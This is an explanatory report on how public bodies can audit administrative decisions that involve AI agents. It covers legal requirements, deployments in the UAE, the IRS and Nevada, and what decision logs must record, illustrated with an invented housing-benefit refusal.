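# Auditing government decisions made with AI agents: logs, registers and appeals

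## What is an agent-mediated government decision, and what does auditing one mean?

An administrative decision is a ruling by a public body on one person's or firm's rights, duties or benefits, such as granting a permit, assessing a tax bill or refusing a claim for support. Public bodies have used computers to help with such rulings for decades, and some governments now let AI agents gather evidence, draft findings or settle cases outright. An agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and databases. An agent-mediated decision is an administrative decision in which an agent decides, recommends, or assembles the file an official uses to decide. Auditing such a decision means checking it afterwards against the law, the facts and the public body's own rules.

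The law behind that checking was developed for human officials. According to the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025), England and Wales have no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state, and judicial review, in which a court tests whether a decision was lawful, is not well suited to scrutinising them. The Commission, a statutory body that proposes changes to the law, thinks building such a framework could fairly be called "the most significant current challenge in public law". The New Zealand Law Commission described a similar gap in its own country in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

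### What a decision has to carry

A lawful decision requires more than a correct result. A statute must give the public body the power to decide, and a person or office must hold that power. The decision also needs evidence of the facts, reasons that connect the facts to the legal rule, notice to the person affected, and a way to challenge the outcome. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, says outsiders should be able to establish who made a decision, under what authority, and how. A printout of the outcome is not an adequate statement of reasons, which would typically give findings on the material facts, weigh the evidence for them, explain why the decision is preferable to the alternatives, show that the body applied the right legal test within its powers, and list the ways to appeal.

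Software that makes government decisions raises awkward questions about authority and responsibility. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, addresses them in its *Instructor Guidance Note*, updated in March 2026. Under the note, a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, and the statute must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility. Drafters usually do this with a legal fiction that treats the system's decision as the nominated person's own. A claimant can then hold that person answerable, but the fiction doesn't show an auditor who, if anyone, weighed the evidence.

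A person can challenge a decision through internal review, in which the same body reconsiders it, or through an appeal to an independent tribunal or court. The Law Commission points out that internal review settles far more social security, immigration and tax claims than tribunals and courts do. Either route works only if the decision is contestable, meaning that the affected person can in practice learn the grounds for it, challenge them and have the decision changed.

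### A wrongly refused housing benefit

The worked example from here on is an invented case. A housing benefit has a limit of 1,800 a month on regular income. A claimant earns 1,500 a month and so qualifies. In March the claimant's employer also paid a one-off 900 in back pay. The agency's AI agent reads the March payslip, records a monthly income of 2,400 and drafts a refusal. An official approves the draft in 40 seconds. The agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, of which 200,000 are refusals.

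This is a wrongful refusal, meaning one that the law and the true facts do not support. The error was to treat the month's total pay of 2,400 as regular income when it included back pay. Nearly everything about the refusal still looks in order. The agency has the power to refuse, an official has signed, and the notice gives a reason that is valid on its face, since 2,400 is more than 1,800. The employer did pay 2,400 that month. To find the error, somebody has to open the payslip and notice the line for back pay, or compare March with February.

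Hardly anyone will have time to review each decision. Spending forty seconds on each of a million decisions would take about 11,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly seven officials. At half an hour each, the work would take more than 300 officials a year.

### What rules, scores and agents leave to check

How much an auditor can check depends on the kind of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by what each allows officials, citizens and auditors to do. For checking a decision, the classes fall into three groups: fixed rules, statistical scores, and systems built on general-purpose models, including agents.

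With fixed-rule automation, people write the decision rules into code. Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which determine eligibility for public benefits, work this way. An auditor can read a rule, compare it with the statute, and rerun the same case. Failures in these systems have typically come from wrongly coded rules. But the auditor also needs the outcomes, because a rule may exclude a group that doesn't appear in the code. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that declines benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may shut out women who took maternity leave.

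Statistical scoring derives its rule from past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a formula that combines weighted factors into a probability. An auditor can inspect the weights and see which factors raise a score. The weights of a deep neural network can also be inspected, but even an expert can learn very little from them. The auditor instead tests the network's behaviour by changing one detail of a case at a time and comparing the outputs, so any explanation of a single score is an approximation.

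An agent is as opaque as the neural network inside it, and it adds further complications. An outside company usually trained the underlying model, so the government agency controls neither its training data nor its design. An auditor also has to judge a series of actions instead of a single score, including which databases the agent queried, which documents it opened, what figure it copied and what text it wrote. Professor Jie Lu told the Senate inquiry behind the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* that generative AI can produce different content from the same input, so rerunning a case is a weak test. That leaves the auditor to compare the record of the agent's steps with the evidence it had.

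A language model can fluently give reasons for a decision, but Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* that nothing guarantees the reason a model gives is the reason it used. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the problem in terms of the administrative record, the file in which an agency documents the information it considered, the alternatives it weighed and its reasons. When a frontier model decides, its reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of internal activity that people cannot currently interpret.

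Salem concedes that human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, and that courts have long handled this by policing procedure instead of motive. But he doubts that this approach suits AI, because a model, unlike an official, swears no oath and has no whistleblower protection. His doubt seems fair as far as motive goes, but it matters less in the housing benefit case, where nobody needs to know why the model produced 2,400. An auditor can use the payslip and the benefit rules to establish that the figure is wrong for the purpose, and the trace to establish which document it came from.

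### Deciding, recommending, assembling the file

OPC lists five uses of an automated system: making a decision, recommending one, offering commentary on law or policy, generating a summary or preliminary assessment, and automating part of the fact-finding. These reduce to three roles for an agent. It makes the decision if its output takes effect without an official's approval. It recommends if it proposes an outcome that an official can accept or reject. It assembles the file if it finds, selects, extracts or summarises the material that somebody else uses to decide. One agent can fill several roles in a single case. The housing agent assembled the file, which is where the error arose, and then recommended a refusal.

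Assembling the file deserves serious attention, although a public body might see it as clerical and leave it out of its account of where it uses AI. The best authority for this is a case that has nothing to do with computers, the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). A man whose visa had been cancelled sent the minister representations that ran to 213 pages with supporting material. Officials gave the minister all of it, along with a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing. The minister read only the summary and the draft, then signed the draft. Two lower courts held that a minister who takes such a decision personally must read the actual representations. The High Court disagreed, holding that the minister may lawfully read only a summary if it is accurate and gives a full account of the essential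 content.

That condition matters most. The court quoted earlier judgments to the effect that a minister who relies on a summary sees the case largely as the department saw it, and that if the summary omits a material fact the minister is bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider it. The omission makes the decision defective, however conscientious the person who signs it. By the same reasoning, the official in the housing benefit case who saw "monthly income: 2,400" and no mention of back pay did not consider the claimant's real circumstances. The analogy is limited because the court was dealing with civil servants, whose knowledge the law treats as the minister's own, and had no occasion to consider whether the same latitude extends to a summary written by software.

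The draft reasons that the minister adopted stated that he had considered the documents the man submitted, but the courts found that he had not read them. For an auditor, an official's signature under such a statement is poor evidence of what the official looked at.

A related problem has arisen in European data protection law over credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay, and a bank then decided on the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in legal protection, according to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. A score indicates an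 outcome more directly than a summary of evidence does, so it is unclear how far this reasoning applies to an agent that only assembles files.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues more generally that the official keeps formal sign-off while practical judgment moves to whatever layer filters the records and writes the draft. When approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the underlying record, it is rational to rely on the draft. Niu argues mainly from the history of Chinese imperial secretariats, and the paper's statistical test, on ten countries, concerns how often AI failures become public, so it is not evidence about individual rulings. The practical proposal does not depend on this evidence, however. An audit should cover the material that a system retrieved and then left out, as well as the sources it cited. In the housing benefit case, the omitted material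 might be the February payslip, showing 1,500.

### Three kinds of audit

An audit needs an object to examine and a standard to judge it by, as *Data Patching* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. People use "audit" for at least three exercises, each with a different object and standard.

In a reconstruction, the auditor checks whether the law and the true facts support a single decision and, if they don't, finds where it went wrong. The auditor starts with the decision log, the time-ordered list of entries that a system writes while it handles a case. But the auditor can't verify an entry reading "income: 2,400" without the payslip, and so needs the whole decision record: the log, the evidence, the rules and software versions in force at the time, what the humans did, and the notice sent. An internal review or an appeal is in effect a reconstruction that the affected person starts,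 and it is the only one of these mechanisms that can change the outcome for that person.

Reconstructing the claimant's case would not show how many other people the same misreading affected that year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that one error in the design or operation of an automated system can produce a very large number of wrong decisions. For error estimation, auditors draw cases at random, reconstruct each one, and infer the error rate for the whole million. The Law Council of Australia recommended random audits by humans in its evidence to the Parliament of Australia. Appeal results cannot replace a random sample, even though they already exist, because people choose whether to challenge a decision, and those who never do may differ from those who do. Appeals give only a reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that are changed in the challenger's favour. An error rate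 measured in May may no longer hold if the agency changes the model or its instructions in June.

A compliance check tests whether an institution follows its own rules and legal duties. Registers matter most here. A public register is a published list of the automated systems that public bodies use. An agent registry is a directory that gives each running agent an identifier, an owner, a version and a set of permissions. It also helps with reconstruction, because it links a log entry to a particular version of a particular agent. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions to see whether they disclosed this, as freedom of information law requires (OAIC, *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*). The full report, *Automated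 decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate and the types of system they use. This kind of check can be done without opening claimants' files, so it cannot show whether any claimant got the right decision.

The three exercises can produce different results for the same agency. Suppose the housing agency lists its agent in the public register, names a responsible official, and requires that official to open the source documents before approving a refusal. It passes on the first two counts. To assess the third, an auditor would need the log to check whether the official opened the payslip during those 40 seconds, and a sample of other refusals to check whether that was usual. Even if every official had complied, the claimant would still not receive the benefit until somebody corrected the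 figure.

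## Where do governments already use agents in decisions, and on what scale?

The available figures are not enough to count the government decisions that involve AI agents. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan, but it is at an early stage. One Emirati ministry reports completing about 13 million transactions without human intervention in less than a year, but that total includes ordinary automation as well as AI. The US tax authority and the state of Nevada have explained what their tools do, but not how many cases the tools have handled.

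### The Emirati plan for half of government

On 23 April 2026 the UAE Cabinet announced that half of federal sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. In the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says that AI models can already run a series of actions "without human intervention". He also calls AI a partner that will "support decisions". An official can answer for a decision that an agent only supported, but if the agent acted alone, an auditor can turn only to its record and whoever set it up.

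Officials have gone back and forth between the two ever since. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, from 12 May, describes models that make decisions "independently". In August the project's organisers told more than 100 federal officials that the core principle was "human leads, AI enables", according to Aletihad, which carried the state news agency's report. The organisers also presented frameworks for classifying tasks, but the report gives no classes or examples. Such a framework could settle which decisions an agent may take alone, and an auditor should ask for it first.

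On 18 May, the Cabinet approved the first list of services to convert. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* divides the list into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, but doesn't name any specific services. So someone applying for a permit or benefit can't tell from it whether an agent will handle the application.

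Under the same framework, each ministry forms a team, headed by its minister, that introduces the agents, sets the targets and chooses the indicators for judging whether the change has worked. In April the prime minister had said that the government would assess ministers and directors general on their ability and speed in adopting the technology. The ministers whose teams choose the indicators therefore have a career interest in fast adoption and in results that look good. A separate auditor could correct for that, but neither the April nor the May announcement provides for one. Both promise some form of assessment of performance, impact and productivity, but neither mentions complaints or appeals by the people whose cases the agents handle.

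Later in May the government launched its first four agents, which were more modest than the speeches had suggested. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as help for staff. One supports procurement teams, one finds information for employees who deal with the public, and one manages IT services. The fourth, for tax auditing, comes closest to ruling on somebody's obligations. It is meant to improve data verification and tax review, but it is unclear whether it proposes assessments or only checks figures. The government did not say how many returns it covers.

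The UAE government plans to add more agents. In June it announced 90-day sprints in which 50 federal bodies would develop them, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026). Officials in the programme examined ten areas of internal work, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* lists internal audit among them. If agents take on internal audits, the government will need a way to check those agents too.

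### The November strategy and FedAI

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report from the state news agency, lists the targets. Besides the 50 per cent shift, the government wants to train 80,000 employees, run at least 90 per cent of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure, at least halve the time operations take, and improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90 per cent. Two days after the approval, it named 17 technology partners for the platform (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

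FedAI could matter a lot for auditing because it includes a National AI Gateway, which the Cabinet describes as a single secure point of access. If every agent's requests pass through it, the government could log them all there in one format instead of relying on each ministry to build its own log. But the Cabinet has presented the gateway as a matter of security and convenience, and its description leaves open whether the gateway will keep such logs, for how long, and who may read them.

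The accuracy target is hard to interpret, because an agency that already decides 95 per cent of its cases correctly cannot become 90 per cent more accurate. The government may mean that it aims to remove 90 per cent of errors. If 5 per cent of the invented housing agency's million yearly decisions were wrong, that would reduce wrong decisions from 50,000 a year to 5,000. Testing such a claim requires an error rate measured before agents were introduced, and the published targets include no such baseline.

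The 50 per cent has a similar problem, because a government can count services or cases. If it converted ten rarely used services but not one with ten million applicants, it would score well by services and close to zero by cases. The result also depends on what "move to agentic AI" means. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, said the target is achievable if it covers services that AI merely assists, particularly simple ones with many cases. He thought that trust, governance and accountability still held back full autonomy in complex areas. The first four agents fit his reading of the target better than they fit the April speech.

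Two other Cabinet decisions could affect what an auditor finds. In April the Cabinet made digital records the official source of core government data and adopted a policy of collecting data once and sharing it between bodies. This should make it easier to trace a figure's source, but it could also spread mistakes. If the housing agent's figure of 2,400 entered a shared record as the claimant's monthly income, other agencies might rely on it. In November the Cabinet told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira, an assistant due in March 2027 that will let people ask for services in their own words. A person's conversation with Mira may then become the first document in the file, and a misunderstanding there could put an error in the application before any official or deciding agent sees it.

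### Permits that software already grants

The labour ministry has reported more results so far than the federal programme. The Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE, 2025) counted about 13 million transactions "without human intervention" between 1 January and 10 December 2025. It attributed them to "automation and artificial intelligence" together and did not give separate figures for each. Some were surely administrative decisions in the sense used here, but a transaction can also be a routine filing that requires no decision.

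The ministry gave more detail on work permit quotas, which limit how many permits a firm can obtain. Its system checks a firm's eligibility and grants an initial quota automatically. When a firm asks for more, predictive models estimate its needs and approve some requests, while others go to a committee. Between February and October 2025, the system processed about 175,000 of 310,000 requests automatically, or 56 per cent. Additional requests that need no human review now take one second, down from ten days.

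These are real decisions in large numbers, though predictive models of this kind look more like the statistical scoring described in the first section than like agents. The ministry says the system approves some requests automatically and a committee handles the rest, without mentioning automatic refusals. If that is how it works, the software's errors are mostly quotas it should not have granted. A firm that receives too large a quota has no reason to appeal, as a refused firm would, so someone would have to sample the approvals to find these errors. The ministry adds that the system learns from new data and refines its predictions over time, so a request it approved in October might have gone to the committee in February.

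The same ministry also runs an AI verification agent that is closer to the housing agent. MoHRE says it checks identity cards, passports, employment contracts and photographs for work permits. It cut the time to check a transaction from ten minutes to less than one. The agent fills the file-assembling role when it reads contracts and passes on what they contain.

MENA Startup Digest's *MOHRE Completes Nearly 16 Million AI-Powered Transactions in H1 2026* reports that the ministry completed nearly 16 million transactions in the first half of 2026. These went through "AI-powered services" that reduce manual work, which is a looser description than "without human intervention", so this total and the earlier one do not show that fully automated decisions have more than doubled.

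Dubai's ports authority handles about 44,000 permit transactions a year, covering matters such as dangerous goods and ship refuelling. According to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Ports Authority launches AI-powered smart permit system*, the new system instantly issues permits for requests that fully meet the technical and safety standards and sends exceptional cases to a person. The 44,000 figure is the total workload, and the authority's description does not include how many requests are handled each way.

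Dubai Municipality's planned agent for building permits is the clearest example of one that would decide alone. According to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai redefines the future of building permits with an AI system*, the agent will read architectural drawings, check them against the Dubai Building Code, check structural safety and building services such as plumbing, compare the documents with one another, and issue the permit. The municipality announced the project on 9 August 2026 with a 26-week schedule, so the agent would be in full use for villas in about February 2027 at the earliest. The municipality plans to run a pilot with selected engineering firms before that.

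An applicant whose design fails will get immediate feedback on what to change, which is more than many applicants get when a human refuses them. The municipality will limit manual review to exceptional cases. It hasn't said what makes a case exceptional, or whether an applicant who thinks the agent has misread a drawing can ask for a human review. As with the work permit quotas, an applicant might not challenge a wrong approval, and here the error could harm whoever later lives in the building.

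The Emirati tax authority uses AI to verify refund amounts and suppliers' tax numbers when citizens building homes claim tax refunds, according to Nukta. The scheme had paid about 3.72 billion dirhams from its launch to the end of March 2026, but that total does not show how many claims the AI checked or how many it reduced.

### A US tax agent that builds the case

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is testing an agent with a narrower job. Jim Clifford, who directs the agency's work on the integrity of tax returns, described it to Bracken on 13 November 2026 (*IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, 2026). Machine-learning models already search returns for anomalies, and the agency compares the flagged returns with other data to judge the risk of identity theft or fraud. The agent would then organise the correspondence with the taxpayer, read and summarise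 the pages the taxpayer sends back, build a case and hand it to an employee to decide.

This work can involve judgment, although Clifford calls it "clerical, rote work" and says that making judgments will remain a human task. A taxpayer might reply with thirty pages, including a letter from an employer explaining that it had issued the same wage form twice. The agent then has to judge whether the letter matters enough to mention in the summary. If the agent leaves it out, the employee decides without the taxpayer's best evidence. The Australian judges saw the same danger in the minister's summary.

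There are still sensible reasons to use the tool. Employees who spend less time sorting letters can settle more cases, so taxpayers caught up in a fraud check could get an answer sooner. Bracken also cites an estimate from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that tax fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. An agent that summarised every reply accurately and linked each statement to the page it came from might even leave a better file than a hurried employee would.

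None of the numbers in Clifford's account measures whether it does so. He says the IRS is "99% accurate" in thwarting identity theft refund fraud, but that figure concerns the agency's existing defences and does not show how often it wrongly holds up an honest taxpayer. The roughly one billion attempts a month he mentions are attempts to obtain information, so they do not indicate the agent's caseload. He gave no deployment date or number of pilot cases. The IRS intends to extend the tool to other areas once it has proved successful, but Clifford did not say what result would count as success. Bracken's article does not mention logs or how a taxpayer could challenge a faulty summary.

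### Nevada's drafts of appeal rulings

Nevada has introduced AI into appeals over unemployment benefit. A person who is refused benefit can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Nevada calls this an appeal, but the referees work with the department that made the decision, so it is closer to internal review as the first section defined it. The department had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding in summer 2024, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll. Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that more staff was not necessarily the answer, because referees need specialised knowledge of state and federal law (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025).

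The department hired Google to build a tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant text from a database and a language model writes an answer based on it. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), from the Fordham University law journal IPLJ, explained that the department supplies hearing transcripts and rulings so that the system can compare a new appeal with earlier ones. The tool reviews the material from a hearing, checks the law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. In this report's terms, it assembles the file and recommends. It is among the simplest systems that count as agents, since it follows a set path through each case.

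By March 2026 the department was preparing to use the tool within weeks. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that when staff tested it on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed. The second fault resembles the housing agent's failure to take in the line for back pay, and a referee who reads only the draft would struggle to notice it.

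Google's contract requires a 90 per cent success rate, meaning that state workers judge nine rulings in ten to be correct. Sewell's department wants a somewhat higher rate. At exactly 90 per cent, a caseload of 10,000 would contain 1,000 wrong drafts for the referees to catch. The standard applies to drafts before the referees review them, and the department has not reported how many errors remain afterwards.

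The tool also saves less time than it first appears to. Officials say it can produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without AI, but human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. A case therefore takes 15 to 35 minutes in total. This saves a lot of time on difficult appeals but none on the easiest. The backlog that led the department to seek the tool has since subsided, and the total price has reached $2.6 million.

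The tool can handle claimants' appeals without their consent. Driscoll, writing after the rollout, adds that they cannot opt out and that it is unclear whether the department will tell them. He openly criticizes the project, but his point about notice does not depend on his view of AI. Claimants who don't know that software drafted the ruling have little reason to check whether it processed every document.

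### How the systems compare

The table sorts the main systems by how far each had progressed, according to the latest accounts. "None given" means the agency's published description of the system, or the press report about it, gives no case count.

| System | Stage | Role | Cases | Logs and challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE federal programme | Announced April 2026, first agents launched in May | Ranges from helping staff to deciding alone | None given | Neither mentioned in the April and May announcements |
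| Dubai villa permits | Announced August 2026 | Decides | None given | Manual review in exceptional cases; logs not mentioned |
| IRS fraud cases | Pilot, November 2026 | Assembles the file | None given | Neither mentioned |
| Nevada unemployment appeals | Entering production, spring 2026 | Assembles the file and drafts the ruling | None given | Rulings can reach a court; logs not mentioned |
| UAE work permit quotas | In production | Approves some requests, refers others | 175,000 of 310,000 requests automated, February to October 2025 | Committee for some requests; logs and appeals not mentioned |

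An agency may keep excellent logs without mentioning them in a press release, but outsiders cannot assume that it does. They also cannot easily judge the scale of agent use from the table, because it has no case counts for the systems that most resemble agents. The one system with a good count relies on predictive models.

Nordic tax and benefit agencies have for years automated large volumes of decisions using fixed rules. When agents make the decisions, an auditor can establish less from one check. Suppose the housing agency instead used a fixed rule that added up everything an employer paid in a month and refused anyone above 1,800. The rule would wrongly refuse the claimant with back pay and every other claimant in that position. An auditor who read the rule could spot the fault once, search the payment data for similar cases and correct them together.

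An agent that reads payslips might separate out the back pay on one employer's form and miss it on another's, or handle the same layout differently after the model changes. An auditor could not infer from one correct reading that the next was correct. So a ministry that reports 13 million automated transactions may be easier to audit than one that reports 100,000, if the 13 million mostly apply fixed rules to reliable data and the 100,000 each depend on an agent's reading of a document. To judge how much work an audit would take, an auditor would need agencies to count these two kinds of transaction separately.

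## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

An agent that reads one payslip correctly may misread the next, so an auditor needs a record of each reading. With a good record, the auditor can trace a decision notice back to the evidence and find any step where they don't match. The agency has to capture most of this information while the agent is working, because nobody can later recover a search result that the system never saved.

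### The contents of a decision record

A sufficient record contains:

- The application and evidence as the agency received them. It should keep the payslip itself, because the figures that software extracts from it are part of what the auditor is checking.
- Every search, with its terms, the sources it covered and its results. If a document is missing from the file, the auditor can then tell whether the agent failed to look for it or found it and left it out.
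- Every tool call, with its arguments and output. A tool is software that the agent runs, such as a document reader, and the arguments are what the agent passes to it.
- The versions of the model, the prompt and the benefit rules. The prompt here means the agency's standing instructions to the agent. An agency that finds a fault can use the version numbers to look for other cases with the same one.
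- The agent's intermediate findings, each linked to its source. These are the facts on which the outcome depends, such as monthly income.
- What officials did and when, including which documents they opened and what they changed.
- The notice that the agency sent. The claimant will challenge the reasons in the notice, which may differ from those in the draft.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, recommended keeping much of this before governments had today's AI agents. They insisted that records capture what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from manuals and specifications. For example, the housing agency's manual may tell officials to open the payslip before they approve a refusal, but only a record of what the official opened would show whether they do.

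### The log of the housing benefit case

The agent's log in the invented case might look like this.

| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Application arrives with March payslip; system stores both |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Agent starts; model version 7.1, prompt version 12, benefit rules of 1 January |
| 3 | 09:14:09 | Agent searches the agency's files for the claimant's two latest payslips; results: February, March |
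| 4 | 09:14:10 | Agent keeps March and drops February; reason code: newer document available |
| 5 | 09:14:13 | Agent runs document reader on March payslip; output: basic pay 1,500, back pay 900, total 2,400 |
| 6 | 09:14:15 | Agent records finding: regular monthly income 2,400; source: March payslip |
| 7 | 09:14:16 | Agent runs eligibility check with income 2,400; output: over the limit of 1,800 |
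| 8 | 09:14:21 | Agent drafts refusal; reason: income of 2,400 exceeds 1,800 |
| 9 | 14:31:05 | Official opens the draft |
| 10 | 14:31:45 | Official approves the draft; source documents opened: none |
| 11 | 14:32:10 | System sends the notice and stores a copy |

The error is in entry 6, where the agent took the total and labelled it regular income. Entry 5 shows that the document reader had worked properly and returned the back pay on its own line. Entry 4 records an earlier missed chance to notice the problem, since the February payslip showed 1,500.

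Suppose the agency had kept only the input (the application and the payslip) and the output (the refusal). A careful auditor could still see from the payslip that the refusal was wrong, but couldn't tell whether the document reader had missed the back pay or the agent had misclassified it. These faults need different repairs. The auditor also wouldn't know that the agent had found the February payslip, or that the official had opened neither payslip. If the agency instead treated the figure passed to the eligibility check as the input, the record would contain only an income of 2,400 and a refusal, and the decision would look correct.

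The full log also helps other claimants. The agency could search its 200,000 refusals for cases where the document reader found back pay and the agent recorded the total as regular income. If human officials had made the same mistake, the agency would probably have no record of which payslip line each had used.

### How to test whether a log is good enough

An agency can log a great many events and still leave out the one detail an auditor needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define five properties that a log must have before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

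- Action recoverability: the log includes each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry reading "document reader ran successfully" covers the action but omits the back pay.
- Lifecycle coverage: the log includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers. If the agent had first drafted an approval, hit an error and then drafted a refusal, the auditor would want to know.
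- Policy checkability: an auditor can use the log to decide whether the system followed a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the log links an action to everyone and everything that brought it about, including an agent that delegated the task to another agent.
- Evidence integrity: the log has protection against undetected changes, which the next section takes up.

Their most useful result concerns the third property. An auditor needs certain fields to check a rule mechanically. If one of those fields is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the auditor cannot determine whether the system complied, however many other events the log contains.

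The housing agency requires an official to open the source document before approving a refusal. Without the last field in entry 10, nobody could check whether officials followed this rule for any of the 200,000 refusals. Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", but it suggests that an agency should first write down the rules it expects an auditor to check, and then choose what to log.

The approach is limited to rules that software can check from recorded fields. Software can check whether an official opened a document, for example, but deciding whether a payment counts as regular income may need legal judgment. A log with all five properties would only give the auditor the information needed to make that judgment.

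Nian and colleagues also offer evidence that such logging is practical. Their software intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run, checks them against policy and saves the details. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. The software recorded which component made a call, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. All the evidence comes from tools the researchers built themselves, and they have not yet audited a complete system from end to end. Still, the narrow finding that saving a tool call takes little time is easy to believe.

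*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) is much more pessimistic. It divides a decision record into six parts: the context, the logic, the boundaries between systems, quality indicators, any human override, and timing. Solozobov judges that a fixed-rule system supplies five of the six by its nature and an agentic system supplies none, because its decisions, evidence and responsibility are spread among agents.

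That score is his analytical judgment of a type of system, not a measurement of one. It seems too harsh for the housing agent, which works alone on the agency's own files and could fill in most of those parts from the log above. It is more plausible for an agent that hands work to other companies' agents, because each company may hold only part of the log. Nian and colleagues also leave that problem open.

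### Options and documents that the agent rejected

A log of everything an agent did can still omit what it might have done instead. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes saving a "decision artifact" for each choice, which would contain the request, the policy versions that applied, the circumstances at the time, all the options considered, the plan chosen, the reasons for rejecting the others, and the evidence used to rank the options.

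Chernov tested a prototype on ten decisions about whether software settings met the rules of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. He asked six questions that an auditor might have to answer from the record alone:

1. Did the system admit the request?
2. Which option did it use?
3. What else did it consider?
4. Why did it reject each rejected option?
5. Was an option available that met the rules?
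6. Can the auditor derive the decision again and check it?

The artifact was enough to answer all six. The ordinary log was enough for two, the first and the fourth.

Much of this gap follows from the choice of comparison. Chernov acknowledges that the ordinary log could not have listed alternatives, because it came from a checker that receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it. He also wrote the questions. The prototype earned full marks even though it completely filled only three of its seven parts. It saved an identifier for the request but not the details, and nothing about the circumstances. A benefits record like this might include a case number but not the application.

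A further weakness of the sixth question is that deriving a decision again shows only that the record is consistent with itself. Chernov took the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules and confirmed that the system had chosen it, which worked all ten times. The housing refusal would pass the same kind of check, because 2,400 does exceed 1,800.

Listing rejected alternatives could nonetheless help in benefit cases. Here, the important alternative was to read the payslip as showing a regular income of 1,500 and a one-off payment of 900. If the record had listed that reading, an official might have noticed it even in 40 seconds. But the housing agent had no existing list of readings to choose from, unlike Chernov's prototype, which chose from a list of settings. The agency would have to ask the model to write one, and the model might leave out the reading that mattered.

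Rejected documents are easier to record, because the software that searches and ranks them can log what it discards. Niu calls this "negative provenance". His proposal separates three groups: material that reached the model, documents that the system found but excluded, and passages it cut because the model can take in only so much text at once. In a welfare case, the record would list the data sources in each group, with standard reason codes and a measure of confidence. Entry 4 is a small example.

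Niu has proposed this but not tested it, and a list of excluded documents cannot include one that the agent never searched for. If the agent had asked only for the latest payslip, the February one would not have appeared anywhere. The auditor would have had to notice from the search terms in entry 3 that the search was too narrow.

### Why rerunning the case can mislead

Running a case again cannot replace the log, because an agent may not give the same result twice. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks among them partly at random. Suppose the housing agent counts back pay as regular income in three runs out of ten. An auditor who reruns the case once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing the correct figure and may conclude that the agent works. The agency can switch off the random choice, but small differences in how the hardware carries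 out the calculation can still change the text.

The original model may also be gone. An agency that rents a model from a company usually has no copy of its own, and the company may retire the version used in the case. The agency's files also change, so in a May audit, a search for the claimant's two latest payslips would return those for March and April instead of the ones the agent used. If the original search results were saved, the auditor can give them to the agent in place of a live search.

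Rerunning a case is still useful for judging how many other claimants might have suffered the same error. If the model version is available, the auditor can run the March payslip a hundred times and estimate how often the agent misreads it. The log remains the evidence of what happened in this claimant's case.

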